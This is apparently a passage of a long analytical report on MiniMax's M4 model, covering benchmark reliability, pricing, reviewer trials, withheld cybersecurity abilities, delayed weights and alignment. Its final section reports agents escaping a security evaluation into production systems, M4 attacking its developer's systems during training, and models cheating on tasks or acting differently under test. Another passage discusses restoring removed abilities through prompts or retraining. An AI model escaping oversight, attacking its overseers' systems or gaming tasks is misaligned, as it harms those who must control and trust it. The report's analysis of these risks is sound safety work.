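| Very long programming jobs | 44.0 on SWE-Marathon, far behind the American frontier | No equivalent in the Intelligence Index |
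| Web and visual design | Automatic score on Code Arena | First among open models on Arena's code leaderboard |
| Finance | Two tests graded by M3.1 Flash | Office and knowledge tests in the index, but no separate finance score reported |
| Computer use | OSWorld, with an invalid comparison to Fable | No equivalent in the index |
| AI research | 38.2 on PostTrainBench v1.2 | No equivalent in the index |
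| Chip design | Among M4's strengths, according to MiniMax | No equivalent in the index |

In each of the first two rows, MiniMax and the outside sources are probably quoting the same measurement. Their agreement therefore shows that MiniMax reported the score accurately, but not that a second test would give the same result. *MiniMax不是慕容复* (佘宗明, 2026) gives Terminal-Bench scores of 56.6% for M4 and 68.2% for Kimi, which are almost certainly the results that IT之家 reports without decimals. FrontierCode-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of the test, and some scores in MiniMax's table come from third parties that tested M4 through its API.

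The evidence for M4's performance is therefore strongest in coding. For computer use, AI research and chip design, readers have to rely on MiniMax's own tests for now.

### Settings that change a score

A model's score can vary considerably with the test settings. One setting is reasoning effort, which determines how long a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis lists M4's default as "max", so its score of 47 is for M4 at its highest reasoning effort, and M4 produced far more output than most models during the test. Customers who choose a lower setting to save time should expect worse results.

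The time limit also affects scores. In the outside run of DeepSWE on 2 June, M3 solved 15 of the 113 tasks (13.3%) within the standard 90 minutes and 19 (16.8%) with extra time, an increase of about a quarter. The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task and the tester counts the best of three independent attempts, its expected score rises to 78%.

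Another choice is the harness, the program that passes instructions to the model and carries out its commands. MiniMax can train M4 in particular harnesses, so the model may do better in those. In February 2026, the operators of SWE-bench, an older programming test, updated its leaderboard by running every model in the same small harness. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the update because the results didn't come from the companies that made the models.

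MiniMax's record gives some reason to care about who runs a test. In June, MiniMax announced that M3 beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and came close to Claude Opus 4.7. M3 then solved about one in eight DeepSWE tasks in the outside run, and it now has 19 points on the Intelligence Index. These results show that a model's high score on one coding test can poorly predict its score on another. They don't prove that MiniMax's June figures were wrong, because DeepSWE and the current index may be harder, and GPT-5.5 might also do badly on them.

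Even two versions of the same test can differ greatly in difficulty. M2 scored 46.3% on the late-2025 version of Terminal-Bench. Among the models in *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher, at 50%. M3, a later model that was meant to be better, scored 2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Version 4.1 must therefore be far harder, and M4's 56% on it represents much more ability than M2's 46.3% on the earlier version.

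M4 is in a better position than M3 was because an independent tester confirmed within two days that it ranks near the top of the Chinese models.

### Memorised questions

A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. SWE-bench is vulnerable to this. Willison describes it as 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and the programmers' actual repairs are public. A model that trained on those projects after the repairs may reproduce a repair from memory. The effect on the score is simple to calculate:

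score = m + (1 − m) · p

Here m is the share of tasks the model has memorised, and p is its success rate on the rest. A model that has memorised 10% of the tasks and solves 40% of the rest scores 46%.

Independent testing doesn't remove this problem, because the model's training data is the same whoever runs the test. Cutting off internet access, as the DeepSWE run did, stops a model from looking up a solution during the test but not from reproducing one it memorized in training.

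M3 scored 2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1% on its science version, less than a model that had memorised many of the solutions would have scored. So if memorisation contributed much to M4's scores on these tests, MiniMax must have added the relevant material after training M3. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of M4's improvement, which was broad enough that the material would have had to cover most of the nine tests. But it could still have added a few points, enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

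The best check would be to write new tasks of the same difficulty after M4's release. If M4 fell from 56% on the old tasks to 40% on the new ones while Kimi stayed near 68%, memorisation would be the most likely reason. If both models kept their scores, there would be little reason left to suspect it.

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, by choosing the version that scores highest. If a company has ten equally good versions and chance moves each one's score by about four points, the highest score will be about six points too high on average. MiniMax used DeepSWE, ProgramBench and AutomationBench to check how well it had merged M4's specialists. That was a legitimate use, but it makes the results on those three weaker evidence than results on tests that played no part in development. Artificial Analysis's index also includes a version of AutomationBench.

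### First among open models, before the weights are out

Most of M4's first places are among "open" models, but MiniMax has only said it plans to publish the weights and has not yet done so. If M4 counts as a closed model, Kimi K3.1 Pro alone leads the open models on the Intelligence Index.

If a model's weights are published, anyone can test a fixed copy and repeat the test a year later. With an API, the company can change the model or its settings at any time, and testers have to send it their questions. Testers should therefore repeat the main evaluations on the published file, which could differ from the model MiniMax serves now, for instance if the company changes the model after the safety evaluations.

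The claim that M4 is among the best Chinese models doesn't depend on its weights. M4 and Kimi are tied on the index, and the results in the table above don't show which is better.

### The distance to the American models

快科技 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 on the Intelligence Index, 12 points above M4. M3 is 40 points below Opus 5.5, so MiniMax closed 28 points of that gap in six months. This is a large improvement for one company, though most of it was catching up with other Chinese developers.

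佘宗明 writes that the gap between open and closed models, which Moonshot's Kimi K3 had narrowed, has widened again in recent months, and that the ten best models in the world are all American. He suspects this is because American companies use AI to speed up their own research, Chinese companies are short of computing power, and the American companies have made their models harder to distill. M4's scores show that the gap remained after MiniMax built a model more than six times the size of its last one, but not which of these causes matters most.

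Yan Junjie accepts that Chinese models have progressed more slowly. He attributes this to base models that were too small and reinforcement learning that wasn't good enough, according to 东方财富网's *逼近3万亿、榨干两颗国芯* (2026), a republished report from Shanghai Observer. M4's size directly addresses the first problem, and MiniMax plans to address the second by spending more on reinforcement learning in the next version.

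MiniMax is already developing the next version, M4.1. Ryan Lee, the company's head of developer relations, said on 5 December that M4.1 would narrow the gap to Opus 5.5, but he did not promise that it would overtake Opus. 快科技 guesses that M4.1 will score about 52, which would leave it seven points behind a model Anthropic has already released.

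## Price, speed and reviewers' trials

M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have the same score on the Intelligence Index, but M4 costs much less per token. According to 第一财经, MiniMax charges $0.80 per million tokens of new input, $0.05 for cached input and $3.10 for output. Customers in China pay 5, 0.3 and 20 yuan respectively. The cached rate applies when a request begins with text that the service has already processed and can reuse.

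| Dollars per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | – | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | – | 20.00 |

The last three rows show October prices from Willison's (2026) comparison in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Kimi's cached price follows from the 90% discount given in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. DeepSeek's prices come from Franzen's (2026) September report for the technology site VentureBeat. Some of these prices may have changed, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

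M4 costs more than two and a half times as much as DeepSeek's Flash model at peak hours and over five times as much off-peak, so 爱范儿 is too generous in placing it in the "Flash" price tier of cheap, lightweight models. 有机大橘子 says only that M4 is cheaper than many smaller Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT Terra.

M4's output and uncached input cost about 2.6 times as much as M3's. Users had already complained that M3's billing amounted to a disguised price rise. M4's cached input is slightly cheaper than M3's, which fits its design, since a smaller cache on cheap drives costs less to keep.

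### What one agent session costs

An agent usually sends the history of its work again with every call. If it makes 40 calls with an average of 50,000 tokens each, it sends 2 million input tokens in all. Suppose 90% of them qualify for the cached rate and M4 produces 50,000 tokens of output:

0.2 × $0.80 + 1.8 × $0.05 + 0.05 × $3.10 = $0.16 + $0.09 + $0.155 ≈ $0.41

At the Chinese prices, the session costs 2.54 yuan. The same numbers of tokens would cost $1.26 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, $0.23 with M3, and between $0.07 and $0.13 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They would cost $2.52 with Claude Opus 5.5 if Anthropic also took 90% off cached input.

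The bill depends heavily on how much of the input is cached. The M4 session would cost $0.27 with 99% of the input cached and $1.76 with none cached. The service can reuse stored text only up to the first difference, so a programmer can lose the discount by accident, for example by putting the current time at the top of every request.

### Tokens, time and cost per task

The session comparison uses the same token count for every model, but actual counts differ. Artificial Analysis counted 143 million output tokens when it ran M4 through its index, compared with a median of 71.1 million for models in the same price class. The median output price in that class is $10 per million tokens. M4's output therefore cost about $443, which is 38% less than the $711 that a model with the median price and token count would have cost, even though M4's price per token is 69% lower.

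Input cost even more. M4 processed 13.9 billion input tokens, 97 for every token it produced, which would have cost $695 even if all of them had qualified for the cached rate. Output therefore made up at most 39% of the bill, although long reasoning can also add to the input if the agent sends it back with later calls.

To get a cost per task, Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of all the tokens in each evaluation, divides it by the number of tasks, and averages the results:

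cost per task = Σ w(e) · C(e) / n(e)

Here w(e) is the weight of evaluation e in the index, C(e) its total cost and n(e) its number of tasks. IT之家 reports that M4 averages $1.74 per task and Kimi K3.1 Pro $3.68. Kimi costs 2.1 times as much per task, although its token prices in October were 2.5 to 4 times M4's. Unless Moonshot has cut its prices since then, M4 must have used more tokens of at least one kind than Kimi did. M4 ranks only 38th of 98 in its class on cost per task, even though its token prices are less than half the class medians.

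Price lists can also understate the difference in cost between two models. In October, 송 (2026) reported for the Korean news site Wikitree that Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its tokens cost only twice as much. Chinese models are not always cheaper to run, either. In July, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of office work and took nearly an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

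Costs per task are comparable only within one version of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task in October, when the index had ten evaluations, and costs $3.68 on the current version, which has nine. Comparing M4's $1.74 with Kimi's October figure would make M4's cost advantage look much too small.

The results for M3 come from the same index as M4's:

| | M4 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens for the index | 143 million | 105 million |
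| Minutes per task | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 146 | 108 |
| Wait for the answer to begin | 56.5 seconds | 76.6 seconds |
| Cost per task | $1.74 | $1.29 |

An attempt with M3 costs less than one with M4, but customers also pay for failed attempts. If the index score were the percentage of tasks solved, M4 would cost $1.74 / 0.47 = $3.70 per solved task, M3 $6.79 and Kimi $7.83. This calculation is rough because some of the evaluations use other kinds of score, but it suggests that choosing M3 over M4 is unlikely to save money on difficult work.

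M4 takes 16.9 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 for its class, because it produces so much text. It generates 146 tokens per second, almost twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's speed of 77 in October. Moonshot also sells a version of Kimi that is two to three times faster, but charges double for new input and output. M4 generates text 35% faster than M3, but produces 36% more of it. An answer takes nearly a minute to begin, in which time M4 could generate about 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

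All these measurements are for M4's highest reasoning setting, and MiniMax is the only company that serves the model.

### Whether the price covers the cost

有机大橘子 asks why DeepSeek and MiniMax can charge so little when other Chinese developers blame high prices on their circumstances. MiniMax may be selling M4 at a loss to win back customers. The company loses money overall, but its chip measurements suggest it could cover the cost of running the model.

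At the 1,589 tokens per second that MiniMax reported, a Huawei 950DT produces 5.7 million tokens an hour, which sell for about $17.70. The 950DT has no public rental price, but as a rough guide, MiniMax valued the Nvidia H800s that trained M1 at about $2 per chip-hour. Even if a 950DT cost several times that, sales of output tokens alone could cover the hourly cost of a busy chip.

Real revenue per chip is probably much lower, because MiniMax needs other chips to process input and demand falls at night. Artificial Analysis also measured 146 tokens per second, whereas MiniMax's test assumed 100, and faster service usually means fewer users per chip. The price looks sustainable for inference, but it may not also cover the cost of training M4 or developing the next model.

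### Web pages, games and 3D scenes

爱范儿 tested M4 before the launch, mostly by asking it to build things in a browser from code alone. One was a taxi that could skid through the streets of New York, take off vertically and land on skyscrapers. The program had to combine the physics of driving and flying, and it worked on the first try, with the taxi landing on the roofs without sinking into them. M4 also built a futuristic city, a Chinese palace above the clouds, a sky full of lanterns and a race between 50 colliding marbles.

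Copying an Apple desktop tested M4's usefulness better than another impressive scene would have, because the reviewer also asked for changes to the program M4 had built. Much ordinary software work consists of changing existing programs. M4 first built the desktop with a working file manager, notes and a music player. The reviewer then asked it to add a browser that could open live websites and to repair the music player, which went silent when someone dragged its progress bar. M4 traced the fault to the way the program reconnected its audio components, and fixed it without breaking other functions.

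爱范儿 took many of its ideas from projects that developers had shared online, but wrote its own instructions. This makes it less likely that M4 reproduced a published program, though similar code could have been in its training data. The site also ran some projects in other companies' coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, so its good impression of M4 wasn't based only on MiniMax's own software.

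M4 did worst with human figures, especially faces. Some of the larger projects took 40 to 50 minutes, even though output averaged about 120 tokens per second in MiniMax Code. 爱范儿 nevertheless judged M4's front-end coding to be as good as that of GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. It doesn't describe giving either model the same projects, so the comparison is a general impression.

有机大橘子 compared models on particular tasks over two days. In a skiing game, M4 did better than OpenAI's Sol but worse than Opus 5.5. The reviewer also had M4 design a website for a podcast, a task Google's Gemini 4 Neon had already done. Neon had animated a vinyl record to match the podcast's logo, and the podcast adopted that design. M4's site was similar in style but added a sunrise, which the reviewer found showier.

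有机大橘子 rated M4's visual design far above DeepSeek's Flash model and well above Sol, but clearly below Neon and Anthropic's Fable. In a blind test on a simple task, M4 produced another showy animation, with an orange drawn and lit entirely in code. The reviewer's main complaint was "thunderous" overthinking, as even a web page took at least ten minutes. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured, M4 could produce 88,000 tokens in ten minutes, far more than an ordinary page's code requires, so most of the wait is probably reasoning and checking.

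### Office documents, photographs and a stadium

To test M4 on office work, 爱范儿 gave it a fictional company's quarterly review and asked for seven slides. M4 checked the formulas in the spreadsheet, drew accurate charts and corrected its own file. The reviewer thought the slides were ready to hand in after small adjustments. M4 also wrote a report of more than 4,000 Chinese characters on the folding-phone market. It distinguished phones shipped from phones activated by buyers, estimated the effect of rising memory prices, and included arguments against its own forecast.

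爱范儿 concluded that M4 was the best Chinese model for this kind of work but somewhat behind Google's Gemini 4 models. It did not describe any rival model's attempt at either document. It also judged the report by reading it through, which can reveal poor reasoning but may miss a wrong sales figure.

In the Lightroom photo-editing test, M4 took 16 minutes because it found the function that edits many pictures at once. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had taken 40 minutes for the same number of photographs because it edited each one separately. If M4 found that function in only half of its attempts and otherwise took as long as DeepSeek, it would average 28 minutes.

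In the longest trial, 爱范儿 used two copies of M4 to build a component for a ticket website that shows buyers the view from each seat in a stadium. One copy did the work at a very high reasoning setting, while the other, at a medium setting, gave advice and looked for bugs. They produced more than 7,000 lines of code and a three-tier stadium with nearly 50,000 seats, 22 moving players and a crowd that stood and cheered. Pointing at a seat showed its price and a rating of the view, and clicking on it moved the camera there. At one point the row in front blocked the view, and M4 found and fixed the problem itself.

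The job took an hour and a half. Another Chinese model of similar size took three and a half hours with the same instructions. 爱范儿 doesn't name it, though Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the description. If it was Kimi, M4's faster output could account for most of the difference.

### How the trials compare with the measurements

The reviewers chose their own tasks, and neither reports running a task more than once. A single attempt can show that M4 can do something, such as build a working stadium, but it is weak evidence of how often M4 succeeds or which of two models is better. Even if two models are equally good at making skiing games, one game will usually look better than the other.

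Early access is another reason for caution, because a developer can choose reviewers who are likely to be sympathetic. 爱范儿 opened its M4 review by saying that the familiar MiniMax was back. Its October trial of Kimi K3.1 Pro, *实测 Kimi K3.1 Pro，国模终于继续卷旗舰* (Zhang, 2026), had opened with nearly the same line about Kimi. Its enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of which model is better, while the faults it found in M4 are more informative.

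The trials agree with the measurements on several points. 爱范儿's figure of 120 tokens per second is reasonably close to Artificial Analysis's 146, and both reviewers found that M4 could take a long time to finish a job despite its fast output. 有机大橘子 preferred Opus 5.5's skiing game to M4's, and Opus 5.5 also ranks above M4 on the Intelligence Index.

爱范儿 judged M4 more intelligent overall than any earlier Chinese model, but the index scores it level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The site's tests focused heavily on visual work in a browser, which is one of M4's strengths, and included nothing like the command-line tasks on which Kimi leads.

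爱范儿 also found M4 more than twice as fast as a rival on two jobs, while Artificial Analysis found it slower than the median. Both findings can be right, because 爱范儿 compared M4 with one other model each time and the median covers a whole price class. Repeating the stadium job would help show how much of M4's lead was luck. A copy of M4 that generated 120 tokens per second for 90 minutes would produce 648,000 tokens. With the same mix of input and output as the session above, that would cost about $5, so ten runs would cost around $50 per copy.

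## Security tests, withheld abilities and the delayed weights

MiniMax reduced M4's cybersecurity abilities before the launch, so the version that customers and reviewers use is weaker at hacking than the one the company trained. It is also withholding the weights for safety tests. Two weeks before the launch, MiniMax published results from an internal model that broke a series of cryptographic schemes.

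### The November cryptography results

On 20 November 2026 MiniMax published the paper *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, which calls the model MIM. Many of MIM's targets were old entries in the competitions that NIST, the US standards agency, uses to choose cryptographic standards. Researchers submit designs, others spend years looking for weaknesses, and NIST adopts a few of the designs that hold up.

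MiniMax took these entries from CryptanalysisBench, a collection by researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere. It used the harder part, which has seven challenge schemes and 135 publicly reviewed schemes with no known practical attack. A model can't do well on this part by remembering a published attack.

| Past NIST candidate | Purpose | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | Hash function | Collisions | 0.045 seconds |
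| Blender-256 | Hash function | Collisions | 0.36 to 2.3 seconds |
| LOCKER | Post-quantum encryption | Recovered the shared secret | 2 seconds |
| ROLLO-I-128 | Post-quantum encryption | Recovered an equivalent secret key | About 6 seconds |
| DRS | Post-quantum signatures | Forged signatures | 0.1 to 0.8 seconds |
| RQC-128 | Post-quantum encryption | Recovered encrypted messages | 0.41 seconds |

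(Post-quantum schemes are meant to withstand quantum computers.)

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, which could let a fraudster swap one contract for another after someone has signed it. With a sound 256-bit function, finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second.

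The attacks on the first four schemes exploit the designs themselves. Those on DRS and RQC-128 exploit errors in the official sample code, so correcting the code would stop them. MIM found more than a dozen previously unreported errors of this kind. MiniMax gives examples from the benchmark but no success rate, so it's unclear how many of the 142 schemes withstood attack.

NIST adopted none of the six as a standard. MIM's break of COLM is more notable because COLM was one of the winners of CAESAR, an international competition for encryption that also detects tampering. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) mentions this result. MIM also attacked shortened versions of ARADI, a recent cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Such attacks show how much safety margin remains but don't break the full cipher.

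The remaining results concern McEliece, an encryption system from 1978. The research institute TII has published McEliece keys of increasing difficulty as a public challenge. MiniMax recovered 94 private keys, 55 of which had no previously published solution, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). The attacks ran up to 43,400 times faster than existing programs.

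Even if that speedup carried over in full to a full-size key with 128 bits of security, an attacker would still need about 2¹¹²·⁶ operations, or 250 million years at a billion billion per second. Each bit of security doubles the attacker's work, so a factor of 43,400 removes log₂(43,400) = 15.4 bits. TechNode notes that the research doesn't establish attacks on AES, RSA or SHA-256, the standards that protect much of the internet.

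MiniMax's researchers checked the results, and the company published papers and code so that others can repeat the attacks. This is strong evidence that the attacks work, because anyone can compute two fingerprints and compare them, or try a recovered key on an encrypted message. Outsiders can't check how much MIM did by itself, since the code works the same however many attempts the model needed. MiniMax says the findings came "primarily" from the model.

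### Whether the internal model is M4

MiniMax's November post doesn't say which model MIM is, and later reports disagree about whether it is M4. CoinLab treats the two as separate. MIM has no public weights or API, though qualified researchers can request access by email. Ma, however, credits M4 with breaking peer-reviewed schemes that no one had publicly reported breaking. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), MiniMax's head of AI safety, Li Guancheng, told the South China Morning Post that "an M4 model" had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST.

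MIM was most likely an unreleased version of M4. When MiniMax published the results, M4 had finished pre-training and was well into reinforcement learning. The breaks that Ma and Li attribute to M4 closely match MIM's, and MiniMax, which was short of chips, is unlikely to have had a second model that strong. Alternatively, MIM may have been a specialist model trained from the same base, which would explain why MiniMax keeps it internal while selling M4.

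In either case, the results don't show what the public M4 can do. Outsiders could find out by running it on the same 142 schemes through the API. MiniMax's published attacks don't break the encryption standards that protect bank data and messages, though AIAIAI.FYI warns that the ability to defeat encryption would endanger both.

### Flaws in open-source code

MiniMax also reported that M4 had found and fixed many previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source code that real services use. According to Ma, M4 did this without drawing on known vulnerability disclosures.

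Outsiders have less to check here than with the cryptography, because Ma's report gives no number of flaws and names no projects. A project's maintainers could confirm that a flaw was real and as serious as MiniMax thought, and that they had accepted M4's repair. If MiniMax published a list of the repairs after users had time to install them, others could verify the finding without learning anything useful for new attacks.

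These abilities are hard to separate from ordinary programming. To repair a flaw properly, a model has to understand how someone could trigger it, and that knowledge also helps an attacker. MiniMax therefore can't remove everything useful for hacking without making M4 worse at the coding work it is sold for.

### What MiniMax is withholding

MiniMax has reduced the public M4's cybersecurity abilities. It plans to offer a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions, and to release the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations. TrustList reports that the company hopes to release the weights within weeks, while 爱范儿 presents that timing as a firm plan.

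Ma says the recipients of the fuller version are a limited set of compliant domestic institutions. Chinese authorities can therefore oversee its use, but the open-source code that M4 repaired is presumably used worldwide. Foreign maintainers would have to rely on Chinese institutions to find and report flaws, or use other models.

MiniMax has not named the outside evaluators or published their tests in the launch materials that TrustList summarises, and AIAIAI.FYI's account of Li's interview doesn't identify them either. It is also unclear what result would stop the release. According to the newspaper's headline, Li suggested that concerns about encryption may make restricted, closed-source AI necessary, so MiniMax could keep some future models closed.

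Delaying the weights also helps MiniMax commercially, because no other company can sell access to M4 until they are published. Earlier in 2026, MiniMax initially kept M2.7's weights closed. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* attributed that decision to business logic, since free models had served to attract developers. The November results make the safety reason more credible for M4, but both motives favor a delay.

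The restrictions also depend on MiniMax's ability to protect its own systems, because a thief who copied the Cyber edition would bypass every condition on its release. In November, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that MiniMax's cloud infrastructure had exposed confidential user data, including data from users who had opted out of storage. HD Moore of the American security firm Dragos said unidentified parties had accessed it. None of this shows that anyone could reach model weights.

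### Whether removed abilities stay removed

MiniMax can block an account, add a filter or replace the model when people use it through an API, but it can't do this for copies of the weights that people have downloaded. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, makes this point in *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A single fixed piece of text could get past that model's safeguards on many different requests, and DeepSeek can't fix the copies that people already have.

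The outcome for M4 depends on how MiniMax weakened it, which the company has not explained in detail. These methods leave very different things in the weights:

- A filter on MiniMax's service blocks certain requests. The published file wouldn't contain the filter, so anyone running the model would have the full abilities.
- Training can teach the model to refuse. The ability is still there, and a clever prompt or a small amount of further training may bring it out.
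- MiniMax could leave relevant tasks or specialists out of training. The model would then have less ability to recover, though it might still learn it.

Evidence from another Chinese model shows that outsiders can improve a model's ability to carry out attacks by training it further. On 27 November the security team MopMonk AI released a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that it had trained further. 机器之心 reports that this version solved 211 tasks (24.3%) on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. That is nearly 60% more tasks than the original model solved, which implies an original score of about 15%.

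This is good evidence that a published model's hacking ability is not fixed at the level its developer chose. It doesn't directly test whether a removed ability can be restored, because the report contains no indication that DeepSeek had weakened the original model's hacking ability. Restoring a removed ability could be easier than teaching a new one, or harder if the developer removed it thoroughly.

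Filtering a model's training data seems to have a more lasting effect than training the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Dr. Web, a German technology site, reported in October that Moonshot had similarly filtered data on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

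Filtering may protect less well against hacking than against biological threats. Designing a dangerous organism requires specialised facts, while hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which M4 has to keep. M4 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment. MiniMax's tests found strong hacking abilities before the restrictions, so if the company applied a filter at the start of M4's training, that filter can't have been fully effective.

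M4's size gives some protection, because few individual criminals own a cluster large enough to retrain it. Governments and well-funded groups could retrain it, and anyone could then use their modified copy through a rented service.

The outside evaluators could measure this risk by trying to restore the abilities before release. The Cyber edition's score would give them a useful upper limit. Suppose that edition solves 40% of a set of attack tasks and the public version solves 10%. If a week of further training raises the public version's score to 35%, the restriction does little to prevent misuse of the published weights. If the score reaches only 12%, the removal has held up well against that amount of effort.

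### Staged release and its alternatives

Other Chinese developers have already delayed weights for security reasons. In August, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically in security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. MiniMax has gone further by weakening the public version and setting no fixed date for releasing the weights.

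Delaying the weights can help defenders if they use the stronger model in the meantime to find and repair security flaws. For example, if approved institutions can repair 60 of 100 serious flaws before the weights come out, attackers will have fewer targets when they get the model. The delay helps little if the institutions don't receive the model in time, or if operators take months to install the repairs.

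Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, found that the model performed well below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. Forkast reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for US frontier models.

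But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With the same chance of success on each attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluators also found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. An evaluation can inform the public about these risks, but it prevents harm only if the developer has decided in advance which results would delay or change the release.

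Supporters of openness argue that independent researchers who can study and run the model will find faults faster than one company's staff. The Next Web reports that when the US government restricted one frontier model, 100 security experts signed a letter arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. They reasoned that attackers would obtain capable models anyway. The article also notes that Zhipu, which argues for open frontier models, benefits commercially from them.

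This argument is strongest when similar models are already available, because withholding one more then makes little difference to attackers. It is weaker for the full version of M4 if its abilities exceed those of existing open models. Just Security published a proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, which would at least base the decision on what a model can do. Tests of open models would need to include deliberate retraining.

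### DeepSeek's policy and China's rules

DeepSeek announced a broader policy at about the time M4 came out. *DeepSeek knüpft Modell-Downloads an Sicherheitsprüfungen* (Dobler, 2026) reported that the company will offer its strongest models for download only after safety checks, under a three-level system. According to Ma, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. MiniMax's known restrictions concern one model and mostly one kind of risk. Outsiders can hold a company to a standing policy more easily because they can compare each release with it, though DeepSeek still judges its own models.

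Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions too. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that the change was "not an abandonment of open sourcing" but a stricter threshold for frontier systems. The newspaper is state-run, so Liu's view may also reflect how Beijing wants others to see the change.

Chinese law regulates public AI services more clearly than it regulates the publication of weights. Rules from 2023 require a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that can influence public opinion. China also has export controls on AI, and in October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had clearance to take their models abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the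 account's assurance that companies could continue commercialising "as usual". The report came almost six weeks before M4's release, so the clearance may not cover a model with abilities MiniMax considers too risky to release.

The government still generally favours openness. Webster (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* expects developers to close some models and publish others. MiniMax's two editions of M4 fit that prediction. There is no evidence that the government ordered the restrictions.

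### Alignment

Almost everything MiniMax has disclosed about M4's safety is about misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. Alignment is a separate problem, concerning whether the model itself does what its developer and users intend. A model that refuses to help any criminal might still cheat on its tasks, hide a mistake or exceed the permissions a user gave it.

Alignment tests meet a practical need. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security evaluation and got into Hugging Face's production systems without any outside criminal directing them, 机器之心 reports. M4 also attacked some of MiniMax's own systems during testing and training, which led the company to strengthen its defences, but Ma's account doesn't make clear whether this was part of an assigned task. The attacks would show dangerous ability either way, but they would also show poor alignment if M4 acted on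 its own initiative.

MiniMax has published work on Mill, a system that checks training tasks for loopholes. Mill could prevent M4 from learning some bad habits, but 雷峰网's account of the technical report gives no figures on how often M4 still cheats after training.

Early versions of M4 also helped prepare its training data and improve its computing infrastructure, according to the Russian security news site SecurityLab. If one of them wrote faulty tasks or overlooked cheating, its mistakes could affect the training of later versions. MiniMax would need people, or models without the same weaknesses, to check this work.

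Accounts of the launch and the technical report include no results from tests of deception, sabotage or unauthorised actions. They also don't report whether M4 behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it does, good results in the other tests would be less reassuring. DeepSeek at least lists loss of control as a risk it will assess.

Even rare misconduct matters for a model that works unattended for long periods. If M4 took an improper action once in every 10,000 tool calls, a job with 4,000 calls, like the browser demonstration, would have a one-in-three chance of including at least one. A test of 300 calls would very probably miss the problem. Evaluators would need records of many long jobs, including what M4 was allowed to do and what it told the user afterwards.
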